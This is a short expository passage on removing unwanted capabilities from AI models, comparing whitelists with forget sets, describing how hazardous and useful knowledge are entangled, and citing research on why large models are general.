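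Omissions from a whitelist are easier to detect than omissions from a forget set. Users will notice and complain if a useful skill is missing, whereas a dangerous skill left out of a forget set survives and may go unnoticed until someone uses it. But each complaint gives the developer a reason to lengthen the whitelist, and every added skill may bring back some of what the developer had hoped to exclude.

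Wanted and unwanted skills can also depend on the same knowledge. When Jin and colleagues removed knowledge of hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the loss on a general knowledge test, although they made up 15 per cent of its questions. A commenter on Casper's post wanted models to lose the ability to deceive but still recognise deception, and doubted that filtering the training data could separate the two. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and hope only for a better trade-off.

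How good that trade-off can become depends on why large models are general, which researchers do not yet know. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a model is general because it has learned many separate, task-specific mechanisms, a developer could in principle transfer only the wanted ones to a smaller network. If its generality comes from a single algorithm, an equally strong narrow model might need that algorithm too, and could then use it for tasks the developer never listed.
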